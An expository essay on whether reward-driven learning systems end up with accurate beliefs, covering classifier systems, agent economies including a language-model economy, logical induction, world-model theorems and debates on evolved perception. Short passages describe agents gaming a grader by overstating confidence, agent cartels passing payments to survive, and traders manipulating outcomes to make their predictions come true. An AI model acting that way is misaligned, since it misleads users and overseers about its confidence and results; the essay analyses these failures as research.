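In 1976, the computer scientist John Holland introduced classifier systems, which are populations of rules of the form "if the situation looks like this, do that". Each rule has a strength, a number that works like wealth. When several rules match the situation, each bids according to its strength and how specific its condition is, and the highest bidder acts, according to the lecture slides for Monash University's *FIT4012 Evolutionary Simulation and Synthesis*.

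Reward often arrives only after several steps, so the system needs a way to pay rules that acted early. In Holland's solution, the bucket brigade, the rule that wins the bidding pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it, and gets money back from the next rule or from the reward.

Suppose three rules act in turn to predict the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Rule A fetches the record of past flips, rule B counts the heads, and rule C guesses the side that has come up more often. Only C earns a reward, which averages 100 per round. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength. A pays its bid to the system because no rule acted before it.

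| | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After round 1 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| After round 2 | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| After round 3 | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |

The reward moves back one rule per round. In the long run, every rule reaches a strength of 1,000, pays 100 and receives 100. Rule A ends up as strong as rule C, although A never receives the reward directly and no part of the system represents why the record of past flips is useful.

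### Selecting rules by payoff or by accuracy

Holland's first working system, built with Judith Reitman in 1978, took some account of accuracy. According to *ZCS Redux* (Bull and Hurst, 2002), it rewarded only rules that had predicted no more reward than arrived. Holland's later design dropped this condition and judged rules by payoff alone. In 1995 Stewart Wilson brought accuracy back in a system called XCS. It still chooses actions by the payoff that its rules predict, but a rule's chance of being copied depends on how accurately it predicts payoff.

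The choice matters when a rule covers more situations than it should. Suppose a lamp shows red or green equally often, and the system must press left or right. On red, the reward is 3,000 for left and 1,000 for right. On green, it is 8 for left and 1,000 for right. Bull and Hurst use these rewards, following earlier work by Tim Kovacs. If each rule predicts its own average reward, the results are as follows:

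| Rule | Average payoff | Average error of its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| On red, press left | 3,000 | 0 |
| On red, press right | 1,000 | 0 |
| On green, press right | 1,000 | 0 |
| On green, press left | 8 | 0 |
| Always press left | 1,504 | 1,496 |
| Always press right | 1,000 | 0 |

"Always press left" is the wrong rule half the time, but its average payoff is higher than that of the correct rule for green. A system that ranks rules by payoff therefore tends to press left on green and collect 8 instead of 1,000. If it always presses left, it averages 1,504 per round instead of a possible 2,000. Ranking by accuracy reverses the order, because "always press left" predicts 1,504 but receives either 3,000 or 8. In XCS, accuracy also favors keeping the rule "on green, press left", because it correctly predicts the payoff of a terrible action. XCS's rules can therefore come to predict the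 payoffs of bad actions as well as good ones.

*Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* (Kovacs, 2004) calls rules like "always press left" strong overgenerals and describes them as the Achilles' heel of systems that select rules by reward. They depend on a bias in the reward, meaning that the right action earns more in some situations than in others. If the correct press on red earned a reward of 1,000, as it does on green, "always press left" would average only 504 and pose no threat. The bias is hard to avoid in tasks with several steps, as Kovacs argued in *Strength or Accuracy?* (2000). With a discount factor of 0.71, a correct step that immediately earns a reward of 1,000 is worth 1,000, while a correct step two moves earlier is worth about 504.

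In the coin market, every trader bets on the same flips, so nobody looks better by facing easier ones. But here the system compares one rule's record on red and green with another's record on green alone. GRPO avoids this particular unfairness in language models by comparing responses to the same prompt.

Payoff selection can produce correct behavior, however. Bull and Hurst modeled a population of 400 rules facing the lamp. When each rule received the full payoff, every rule became "on red, press left", so none handled green. When rules that recommended the same action had to share its payoff, each copy of a crowded rule received less, much as a popular bet pays less in a market. All the surviving rules ended with equal payoffs per copy, the number of rules recommending each action was proportional to that action's payoff, and the system handled both colors correctly.

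This remedy failed when Bull and Hurst raised the payoff for pressing left on green from 8 to 800, and "always press left" again outnumbered the correct rules for green. A more realistic model, in which strengths change gradually, solved this harder task when each new payoff had a weight of 20% but not when the weight was 80%. With suitable settings, a payoff-based system also performed optimally in three maze tasks that it had previously failed. So the same kind of selection can keep or remove an overgeneral rule, depending on how the system splits rewards and how quickly it adjusts strengths in response.

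Kovacs shows that XCS has its own weakness, which is that overgeneral rules can thrive when rewards are noisier in some situations than in others. In a simplified example using the coin and binary reward, the rule "guess heads" should predict a payoff of 0.60. Its average error is 0.48, though no rule can do better on this coin. Now add a second coin that always lands tails, and let the two appear equally often. "Always guess tails" predicts 0.70 and has an average error of 0.42, so it looks more accurate than the correct rule for the first coin and also predicts a higher payoff. Relative entropy would avoid this problem because a coin's own randomness doesn't count against any forecast.

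Even without this problem, XCS selects for accuracy about payoffs. If a grader consistently rewards a false answer, a rule that predicts the reward for that answer is perfectly accurate.

### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum proposed a stricter economy in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999). He named it the Hayek machine after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices bring together knowledge that no central authority could collect.

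Baum's design rests on property rights and the conservation of money. At each step the agents bid for ownership of the whole world, meaning the right to act on it. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward that arrives, then sells the world to the next auction's winner. An agent profits only if it leaves the world worth more than it paid. Money enters only as reward from outside, so agents can't enrich each other by passing payments around. Holland's systems broke both principles, since several rules could act at once and collect payments for work others had done.

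Baum tested the machine on Blocks World, a planning problem in which a program must rearrange stacks of colored blocks to match a target. Given simple features and rewards for partial success, the machine learned to solve problems of any size. In 2000 Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported a version that started from random computer code. It solved almost all random problems with target stacks 200 blocks high, while competing learning methods managed stacks of 8 at most. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

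### Economy of Minds

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this kind of economy with language models. All the agents use the same language model, whose parameters never change, and differ only in their written instructions. One instruction tells an agent when to wake up and another tells it what to do. Each agent also has a fixed bid and some wealth.

At each step, the awake agent with the highest bid acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act receives the reward for the task. All agents periodically pay rent, and an agent that runs out of money leaves the population. To replace it, the system either varies the instructions of a rich agent or corrects those of a failed one. The first time a new agent wakes up, it bids slightly more than the highest competing bid, so the system always tries it at least once.

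The project's web page, also titled *Economy of Minds*, describes one task in which agents edit a program to reduce the cost of sending data between cloud computing regions. The starting program costs about $1,035, and the reward is the fraction of that cost the agents save. Some agents read files, while others plan, edit, build or test, and the auction alone determines which agent acts when.

#### Why a single owner helps

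The lamp example shows how ownership changes the outcome. Suppose "always press left" has a fixed bid of 1,200 and receives 1,504 on average, so it makes a profit. An agent that presses right on green can't displace it, because it would have to pay more than 1,200 for an action worth 1,000. Then a newcomer that bids only on red, and presses left, enters with a bid of 1,201. It wins every red round and receives 3,000 each time. "Always press left" now wins only on green, where it pays 1,200 and receives 8, so it goes bankrupt. An agent that presses right on green can then take its place.

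In this example, the overgeneral agent keeps both colors, and its high payoffs on red make up for its mistake on green, until a specialist appears that can buy the red payoffs. An economy of this kind therefore depends on a steady supply of new agents and on luck in what they propose.

Qi and colleagues prove that, for any situation that keeps recurring, the highest surviving bid ends up within a small margin of what the best available agent earns there. Agents that bid more than they earn eventually go bankrupt, while good agents that bid less have a chance to survive forever. The theorem assumes that good new agents keep getting a chance to enter and that average payoffs stay stable. The stability assumption is strong because an agent's income includes the next agent's bid, and the agents keep changing.

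For agents that guess heads and earn $1 when they are right, the surviving bid would approach 60 cents, an accurate forecast of their income. The system sets each bid when the agent enters, and bankruptcy removes the bids that are too high. No agent needs to have made the forecast, just as Alchian's travelers can be in the right place without having worked out where it is.

Qi and colleagues also consider agents that cheat. An agent that bids aggressively without creating value loses money and disappears, but a group of agents can pass payments among themselves and survive as long as the group breaks even. Bankruptcy then selects among cartels instead of individual agents.

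#### What the experiments found

Qi and colleagues tested the economy on five kinds of task. They limited each agent, for example by giving it a single tool or allowing it only short outputs, and compared the economy with systems that had full access to the task. The table shows their results for mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Economy, average | Economy, best run | Strongest competitor |
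|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (% correct) | 43.9 | 57.0 | 51.9 |
| Financial research (% correct) | 52.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 |
| Scientific research (% correct) | 8.5 | 20.0 | 1.8 on average, 5.0 at best |
| Chip design (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | – | 43.1 |
| Data transfer (cost, lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930 |

The paper's headline result in mathematics, a rise from 15.9% to 57.0%, comes from the best run. The average run does worse than a single unrestricted agent. In the other four tasks, the economy beats the single agent both in its best run and on average. In chip design, the agents repeatedly arrived at an arrangement of calculations that engineers already knew to be effective, though it appeared in neither their instructions nor the reward.

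The market itself may account for only part of the improvement. In financial research, removing the auction lowered the average score by 4.5 percentage points. Stopping the system from correcting failed agents lowered it by 26.5 points, and stopping it from copying successful ones lowered it by 19. Much of the improvement seems to come from a language model rewriting instructions after seeing what worked and what failed. But using many agents without any selection worked badly on the data transfer task, where their best program cost 999.

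Qi and colleagues also added an agent with access to all the financial research tools, to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly and then dropped back to a single copy, while two of the specialist groups grew to between five and eight agents each. Its instructions had become long and general, and specialists with narrower instructions outcompeted it.

These experiments measured success at tasks, so an agent that held a false belief but produced good work would have prospered as easily as one that understood why its work was good.

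### Prices that no trader can exploit

Two theoretical designs make accuracy an explicit goal. The first, described in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016), assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has had time to prove or refute them.

Distant digits of π, too far out for anyone to compute in time, give a mathematical version of the coin. Suppose we claim that each of these digits is 5 or less. Six of the ten possible digits satisfy this, so about 60% of the claims should be true, provided the digits have no pattern that a fast program could detect. For each claim, a market sells a ticket that pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true.

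The possible traders are all the computer programs that run fast enough. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. If the market kept pricing these claims at 50 cents, a simple program could exploit it by buying one ticket at a time and waiting for the result, gaining 10 cents per ticket on average. A market that no fast program can exploit therefore can't keep making this mistake, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its prices for such claims approach 60 cents.

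They also show how to compute such prices. Each day the algorithm brings one more trader into the market and gives it a small budget. Traders that have won money can risk their winnings, so success increases their influence. The algorithm looks for prices at which the traders' combined orders could make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. If the traders as a group want to buy at 55 cents and sell at 65, some price in between balances their orders. If they still want to buy at $1, they can't profit, because a ticket never pays more. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, as long as each trader's orders change continuously with the price.

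The resulting prices are calibrated in the long run. If the market prices infinitely many claims between 55 and 65 cents, and the fraction of those claims that turn out to be true approaches a limit, that limit is between 55% and 65%.

In the markets of earlier sections, the available traders limited how good prices could be. Logical induction avoids this problem by including every fast program as a trader, so whenever such a program can find a pattern, some trader will profit from it. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and the theorem gives no useful bound on how long a particular mistake can last. Logical induction also relies on bets that someone can eventually settle, so traders have no such check on the price of a claim that nobody ever proves or refutes.

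### Hypotheses that promise reward

Logical induction produces forecasts but doesn't choose actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer extended the idea to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. A hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it.

On this account, a rational agent's estimates of reward must not be too high on average in the long run. The agent must also keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, and may dismiss it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what the hypothesis predicted.

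An auction satisfies both conditions. Each hypothesis receives a small allowance and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, makes the decision and collects the reward, and the agent takes the winning bid as its estimate. Since no hypothesis can spend money it doesn't have,

total of winning bids ≤ total reward + total allowances.

The allowances never stop, so even a hypothesis that has lost all its money eventually gets another chance. But the allowances shrink over time, so their average per decision approaches zero. The agent's average estimate therefore can't stay above its average reward.

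Binary reward alone did not distinguish the certain predictor from the 60% predictor, but this auction encourages calibration by making hypotheses pay for the rewards they promise. A hypothesis that predicts heads and promises a reward of 1 loses 0.4 per flip on average and runs out of money. One that promises 0.6 breaks even. One that promises 0.5 would make a profit if it won the auction, but the 0.6 hypothesis outbids it.

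However, it restores calibration about reward. If the grader again adds 0.1 for a confident tone, a hypothesis that recommends a confident "heads" can promise a reward of 0.7 and deliver it. It will outbid a rival that recommends a less confident answer and promises 0.6. The agent learns to estimate its reward correctly but also to overstate its confidence about the coin.

In logical induction, settling a claim tests every trader who bet on it. In the other design, the agent can test a promise about an action only by taking that action, so it must keep testing hypotheses about actions it would otherwise not take.

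### Separate markets for beliefs and actions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has sketched a mind that combines these pieces. Its internal traders bet on future sensory experiences in a prediction market and bid in a separate auction for temporary control of the agent's actions. They also vote on which outcomes the agent should value. They earn money by predicting accurately and by taking actions that lead to reward or improve the agent's prospects, and they pay for the computation they use. Ngo offers this as a rough toy model and has not proved anything about it.

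Keeping the prediction market separate from the action auction gives beliefs about the world their own prices. A trader that recommends a confident "heads" because the grader rewards it can win the action auction, but it still has to bet on the coin in the prediction market. If it pays 70 cents for heads tickets there, it loses an average of 10 cents per ticket to traders with more accurate estimates.

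The separation is incomplete, though, because traders use the same wealth to bet on predictions and to bid for control over actions. If this trader makes a profit of 10 cents per flip in the action auction, it could buy one overpriced ticket per flip forever, much as patient traders with wrong beliefs could cover their betting losses by saving more. A trader could also use its control over actions to make its predictions come true, for instance by causing chaos that only it can foresee.

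Voting adds another danger because a rich trader could vote for rewards it can easily earn. Ngo replies that other traders would notice the easy reward and bid up the price of acting, so the rich trader would profit only from outcomes that only it could bring about. A critic responds that a trader with most of the money could keep outbidding everyone for the easy task, unless the system regularly gave money or control to others at random. Ngo accepts that minds can fail in this way, and compares it to people who join a cult and then look for evidence that the cult is right.

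## When does earning reward require an accurate world model?

Suppose a person loses 3 points for carrying an umbrella and 10 for getting wet. Carrying the umbrella is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 30%. If the true chance is 60%, someone who correctly believes it is 60% earns the same reward as someone who believes it is 40% or 90%, because all three carry an umbrella every day.

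These beliefs can earn different rewards in decisions with other cutoffs. A farmer who should harvest early if the chance of rain is above 50% will lose money by believing it is 40%. An organizer who should cancel a picnic only if the chance is above 80% will lose money by believing it is 90%. For someone who faces all three decisions, any belief between 50% and 80% earns the maximum. With ten cutoffs, at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, that range shrinks to between 55% and 65%.

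With every possible cutoff, only the correct belief earns the maximum. Suppose someone offers a heads ticket on the 60% coin before each flip, at a random price between 0 and $1, and a predictor buys it whenever the price is below the believed chance of heads. The predictor makes a mistake only when the price falls between the believed chance and the true one. For the 50% predictor, this happens on a tenth of the flips and costs 5 cents on average, so the wrong belief costs half a cent per flip. In general,

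average loss per flip = (believed chance − true chance)² / 2.

This is half the extra penalty for the same error under the squared-error rule, so a reward based on squared error gives the same incentive as a very large collection of yes-or-no decisions.

Adding decisions is like opening missing markets, because in both cases a wrong belief is not penalized until some payoff depends on it. The analogy is inexact because a trader's choice of how much to buy gives an exact equation for the trader's beliefs, while a yes-or-no decision shows only which side of a cutoff a belief is on.

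### Adapting to changes

A world model is internal information a system can use to predict what will happen, including what its own actions would cause. Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" proves much less than its title suggests. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and the response could be trivial.

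Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, prove a stronger result about agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. In the umbrella example, suppose we announce that a machine will prevent rain on a certain fraction of days, chosen at random. Someone who knows that the chance of rain is otherwise 60% will leave the umbrella at home if the machine runs on more than half of the days, because the chance of rain is then below 30%. Someone who believes it is 40% will stop carrying the umbrella when the fraction passes 25%, and someone who believes it is 90% will carry it until the fraction reaches 67%. All three carried the umbrella before the machine arrived, but only the person with the accurate belief chooses correctly for every fraction, and we can calculate what each person believes from the fraction at which they switch.

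The theorem also covers beliefs about causes. Low barometer readings coincide with rain, and someone who only observes the two can't tell which influences the other. But if we announce that we will set the barometer to "low" by hand, someone who knows that the weather moves the barometer will ignore the reading, while someone who has the causation backwards will expect rain.

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent chooses well under every random mixture of changes to any variable in the environment, and that it knows what has changed. They also assume that the best decision depends on the environment and doesn't affect it. In almost all such environments, an observer can then reconstruct from the agent's choices alone how the variables that affect the reward influence one another, with the correct probabilities. If the agent's average reward is slightly below the best possible, the errors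 in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links. An accurate causal model is also enough to choose well after any such change.

Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

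Few agents face anything like the full range of changes that the theorem requires. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes will reveal less complete causal knowledge. The 2026 paper *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* addresses the harder case where the agent isn't told what has changed. In its method, the agent plans using a joint belief about the current state and which change has occurred.

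### Pursuing long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must instead pursue many goals in an environment that stays the same. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent has at least two actions and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

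From the choices of such an agent, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with

error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For an action that works 60% of the time, like a flip of the coin, the largest possible errors in percentage points are:

| Longest goal (sub-goals) | At least 90% of the best chance | At least 50% | At least 10% |
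|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23 | 31 | 69 |
| 101 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 22 |
| 1,001 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 6.9 |

An agent that often fails must still contain an accurate model if it does reasonably well on very long goals.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose it will flip the 60% coin 100 times and must bet in advance on either "at most k heads" or "more than k heads". An agent that knows the coin picks "more than k" until k reaches 60 and then switches, so its switching point reveals the 60%. An agent that thinks the coin is fair switches at 50. When k is 50, it slightly prefers "at most 50 heads", which succeeds less than 3% of the time, while the other bet succeeds 97% of the time. The same error of ten percentage points might not matter at all for a bet on one flip.

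This requirement doesn't apply to agents that are optimal only for immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even partial information about the probabilities from such an agent. An agent that wants heads on the next flip needs to know only which available coin is most likely to land heads. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 60% and 50% or 2% and 1%. The umbrella choice revealed slightly more because its trade-offs set a cutoff at 30%.

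Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents learned to handle longer goals, so in this small environment, good average performance was enough for the method to work.

The theorem allows errors about rare events. If an action has a 1% chance of causing an accident, an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible chance of success on goals with up to 101 sub-goals could still yield an estimate of that chance that is wrong by 1.5 percentage points, so the agent might contain no information that the accident is possible.

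"Contain" also has a limited meaning here. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine the model, but they do not show that the agent uses a model to plan. In principle, a huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem. They add that if an agent acts consistently on a model of its own, right or wrong, the same procedure recovers that model. The procedure would return a figure near 50% for the agent that thinks the coin is fair.

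Pursuing many goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to many changes. If the weather and the barometer always change in the same step, an agent can plan from their joint probabilities without knowing which causes the other to change. It needs to know this only if someone may tamper with one of them.

A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information to recover a model, because the improved proof uses only goals that combine two different sub-goals.

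### Models that are accurate only about value

Some programs plan with an explicit model and still predict much of the world badly. Such a program typically plans using Bellman updates, which estimate the value of a situation by adding the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the situations that could come next. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm and colleagues (2020) call two models value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions.

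Suppose a box contains an apple with probability 50%, a pear with probability 10% and nothing otherwise, and either fruit is worth 10 points. The box is worth 6 points on average. A model that predicts a pear 60% of the time and never an apple gives the box the same average value, so a planner using this model makes the same decisions as it would with an accurate one. If pears become worthless, the box is still worth 5 points on average, but the model gives it a value of zero.

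Each value function that a model must get right gives one equation for its probabilities, much as each asset did in an incomplete market. With three possible outcomes, the value functions "10 points for any fruit" and "10 points for apples only" give two equations, and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 gives a third. Only the true probabilities satisfy all three equations.

Grimm and colleagues see an advantage in leaving out some of these equations, because a program with limited capacity can use a simpler model without losing performance. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that ordinary methods of learning a model may waste effort on details that don't matter for the task.

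MuZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and video games without knowing the rules in advance. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) explains that its model learns only to predict future rewards, values and actions. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), Jinke He and colleagues found that this model generalized poorly when they used it to evaluate policies it had not seen, which limits how much MuZero can improve its play by planning. MuZero does well anyway partly because its search favors actions that its current policy already makes likely, and the model is more accurate for those actions.

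The theorems of Richens and colleagues apply to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals, so MuZero doesn't contradict them. A program trained on the score of one game has only one goal, and its model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect how to pursue it.

### Does fitness beat truth?

Biologists and psychologists have long debated a similar question, whether evolution favors accurate perception. The usual view is that it does. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, a paper from the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman's group, quotes the evolutionary theorist Robert Trivers, who argues that our senses give us a detailed and accurate view of reality because the truth helps us navigate it. Hoffman and colleagues argue that evolution instead favors senses that work like a computer desktop, whose icons are useful but don't resemble the circuits behind them.

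Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, who include Hoffman, support this view with a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They compare two strategies for an animal that must choose between signals. The "Truth" strategy works out the most likely state of the world behind each signal and picks the signal whose most likely state is best for the animal. The "Fitness-only" strategy picks the signal with the highest average payoff over all the states that could have caused it. In their example, three foods can each produce either of two signals, which I will not name after the foods but after colors:

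| Signal | Chance of food A (worth 20) | Chance of food B (worth 4) | Chance of food C (worth 3) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8% | 69% | 23% | 5.0 |
| Blue | 20% | 20% | 60% | 6.6 |

The most likely food is B after red and C after blue. Because B is worth more than C, Truth chooses red and earns 5.0 on average, while Fitness-only chooses blue and earns 6.6.

Fitness-only always picks the signal with the highest average payoff, so it can't choose a worse one than Truth does. Prakash and colleagues calculate that, over all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction with a probability of at least (N − 3)/(N − 1), where N is the number of signals. That is 78% for 10 signals and 98% for 100. The calculation assumes that whether the two strategies prefer the same signal is a matter of chance. But if each signal leaves little doubt about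 the state of the world, the strategies will nearly always agree, so these percentages are a poor guide to animals with sharp senses.

The theorem is also weaker evidence against accurate beliefs than its name suggests. Both strategies start from the same correct probabilities, but Truth then discards most of them and treats its best guess as certain. Measured by relative entropy, Fitness-only acts on the more accurate belief, and Truth makes the same mistake as the predictor who is certain of heads. The Fitness-only strategy, as the paper defines it, calculates its averages from the probabilities of states of the objective world, even though the version published in 2021 presents the result as an argument against the assumption that perception infers those states.

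An animal could, however, evolve a preference for blue without representing the foods. If the payoffs stayed fixed, it would do just as well. But if food A lost its nutritional value, red would be worth about 3.5 and blue 2.6. An animal that knew the probabilities could switch to red, while one with only the preference would keep choosing blue.

### Many tasks with the same senses

Several replies to Hoffman rely on changes of this kind. Angelucci and colleagues argue in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that evolution favors at least partly accurate perception when the model includes changes in the environment. Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, gives a family of counterexamples and argues that Hoffman's case depends on an extremely impoverished picture.

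*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed test. It describes a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog can distinguish only a few kinds of pool, it might do best to see very fresh and very salty pools as the same, because both are equally bad for its eggs. But if it also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it goes hungry because it can't tell very fresh pools from very salty ones.

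Berke and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 agents that saw 11 levels of a resource in only two colors. They counted an agent's perception as accurate if each color covered one unbroken stretch of the scale. Agents always knew which task they faced but had to use the same colors for every task, and those that earned more had more offspring. About 99% of the possible color schemes were inaccurate. After 1,500 generations, accurate perception dominated in the following shares of the simulations:

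| Number of possible tasks | Simulations in which accurate perception dominated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The variety of tasks mattered as well as their number. With just two tasks, accurate perception dominated in 10% of simulations when the tasks' payoffs were nearly identical, 91% when the payoffs overlapped by about half, and 100% when they overlapped by about a tenth.

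The result requires senses that stay the same when goals change. If the frog could see pools one way when laying eggs and another way when hungry, each could remain inaccurate. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception is largely fixed, since the lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after we measure them and find them equal. They acknowledge that psychologists dispute this. Their standard of accuracy is also modest, because an agent with two colors can learn only whether a resource is above or below some level.

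Dalla Riva proves a general version in *Between Interface and Truth*. If all tasks share one fixed set of perceptions, the best set keeps two states apart whenever some task that actually arises gives them different payoffs. States with the same payoff on every task can look alike at no cost. If states 1 and 2 have probabilities p₁ and p₂, seeing them as the same adds

p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂) × average over tasks of (difference in payoff)²

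to the average squared error in predicting payoffs.

Suppose a third of the pools are fresh, a third moderately salty and a third very salty. A pool that is good for the frog's current task gives a reward of 1, and a bad one gives 0. If the frog only lays eggs, confusing fresh and very salty pools doesn't reduce its reward. If it spends half its time hunting larvae, the confusion lowers its average reward by 0.083, and if it hunts only 1% of the time, by 0.0017. A frog that can distinguish only two kinds of pool should therefore keep the distinctions that its most frequent tasks require. Adding tasks can increase the number of distinctions that matter but never reduce it.

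Dalla Riva also recounts an earlier objection to Hoffman about animals that must regulate their own condition. An animal that perceives only that its salt level is bad does not know whether to seek salt or avoid it. To know which to do, it has to perceive whether the level is too high or too low.

### Beliefs that are never tested

Even a belief that matters for reward can stay wrong if it keeps the learner from testing it. Suppose in each round a learner can either take half a point or flip the 60% coin and receive a point for heads. A learner who believes that heads has only a 40% chance always takes the half point. Flipping would earn 0.6 points on average, but the learner never flips and so never sees evidence against the belief. Game theorists call such beliefs self-confirming.

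Overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates. A learner who believes heads has an 80% chance flips the coin every time and soon sees that the chance is lower. A learner who only does what currently seems best therefore tends to keep beliefs that are too pessimistic about untried options.

Careful reasoning doesn't prevent this. Suppose a learner starts out considering every chance of heads equally likely, updates by Bayes' rule, and flips the coin as long as the estimated chance of heads is at least 50%. Once tails has come up more often than heads, the estimate falls below 50% and the learner stops flipping for good. If the true chance of heads is 60%, two thirds of such learners eventually stop.

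A trader in the coin market loses money from the same pessimism, and a language model in pretraining gets a score whatever it predicts. But a reinforcement learner can test an option only by choosing it.

Competition between heuristics can help only if one of them already chooses the neglected option. A heuristic that always flips the coin earns 0.6 per round rather than 0.5, so it will spread, though slowly under policy gradient if it is rare.

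Deliberate testing is more reliable. Suppose the pessimistic learner holds its belief as firmly as if it had already seen 10 flips with 4 heads, and it flips the coin in one round out of every 100. The learner expects this to lose a thousandth of a point per round at first. After about 1,000 rounds, it will have seen 10 more flips, typically with 6 heads, and will consider the coin as good as the half point.

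An agent with a false belief of this kind would not meet the conditions of the world-model theorems, because some goal or change in the environment would make the neglected option the right one. But the theorems describe agents that already succeed under those conditions. Richens and Everitt caution that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't mean training on a simple reward will produce one, since the training data may not contain enough information to identify it.

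## When does a false belief earn more than a true one?

In the last section, rewards sometimes failed to correct errors. A stronger claim is that a false belief can earn more reward than a true one. A general reason to doubt this is that someone with a true belief could do anything that someone with a false belief does, and would then earn the same if rewards depend only on actions. So for each supposed advantage of a false belief, we can ask whether a true belief with a better decision rule would earn as much.

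### Unequal costs

Suppose a household loses 1 point for a false alarm and 99 points for a missed fire. A smoke alarm that estimates the chance of fire correctly should sound whenever that chance is above 1%. At a 5% chance, the household loses an average of 4.95 points if the alarm stays silent and 0.95 if it sounds, so the alarm should sound even though there will be no fire 19 times out of 20.

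A second alarm multiplies the true odds of fire by 99 and sounds only if the resulting estimate is above 50%. It turns a true chance of 1% into an estimate of 50%, so it sounds in the same cases as the first alarm. The exaggeration therefore earns exactly as much as accuracy, but it becomes a handicap if the penalties change. If sprinklers reduce the penalty for a missed fire to 9 points, the accurate alarm's cutoff should rise to 10%, which follows directly from the penalties. The exaggerating alarm's cutoff should rise to 92%, but nobody can work out that figure without knowing how much the alarm exaggerates.

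In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) apply similar reasoning to human psychology. Their error management theory holds that if one kind of mistake was regularly worse for our ancestors than another, natural selection should have favored a bias toward the less harmful one. For example, people tend to expect an approaching sound to arrive sooner than it does, and being ready too early is usually safer than being ready too late.

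Their main example is a long, thin object in the grass. A walker should treat it as a snake if

probability of the evidence if it is a snake / probability of the evidence if it is a stick > (number of sticks per snake) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If there are nine sticks for every snake, and missing a snake is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 9/50, or 0.18. The walker should then step back even if the evidence fits a stick five times better than a snake, since that ratio is 0.2.

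A walker who steps around a stick in case it is a snake may not hold a false belief. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", and by that definition the walker does believe the stick is a snake. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, weigh the objection that cautious action needs no false belief. People look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure that no car is coming, and if they had to bet their lives on whether the road was empty, they might well bet that it was. They believe only that a car might be coming, which is not a mistake.

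In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) give a threshold for acting. If a miss is z times as harmful as a false alarm, someone who minimizes average harm acts whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1/(1 + z). For the snake, this threshold is 2%, so a walker who correctly estimates a 3% chance of a snake will step back, though there will be no snake 97% of the time.

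*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) tested the two explanations against each other. In the experiment, unequal costs changed people's choices, but a prompt meant to activate a suspected bias toward detecting other agents had no detectable effect.

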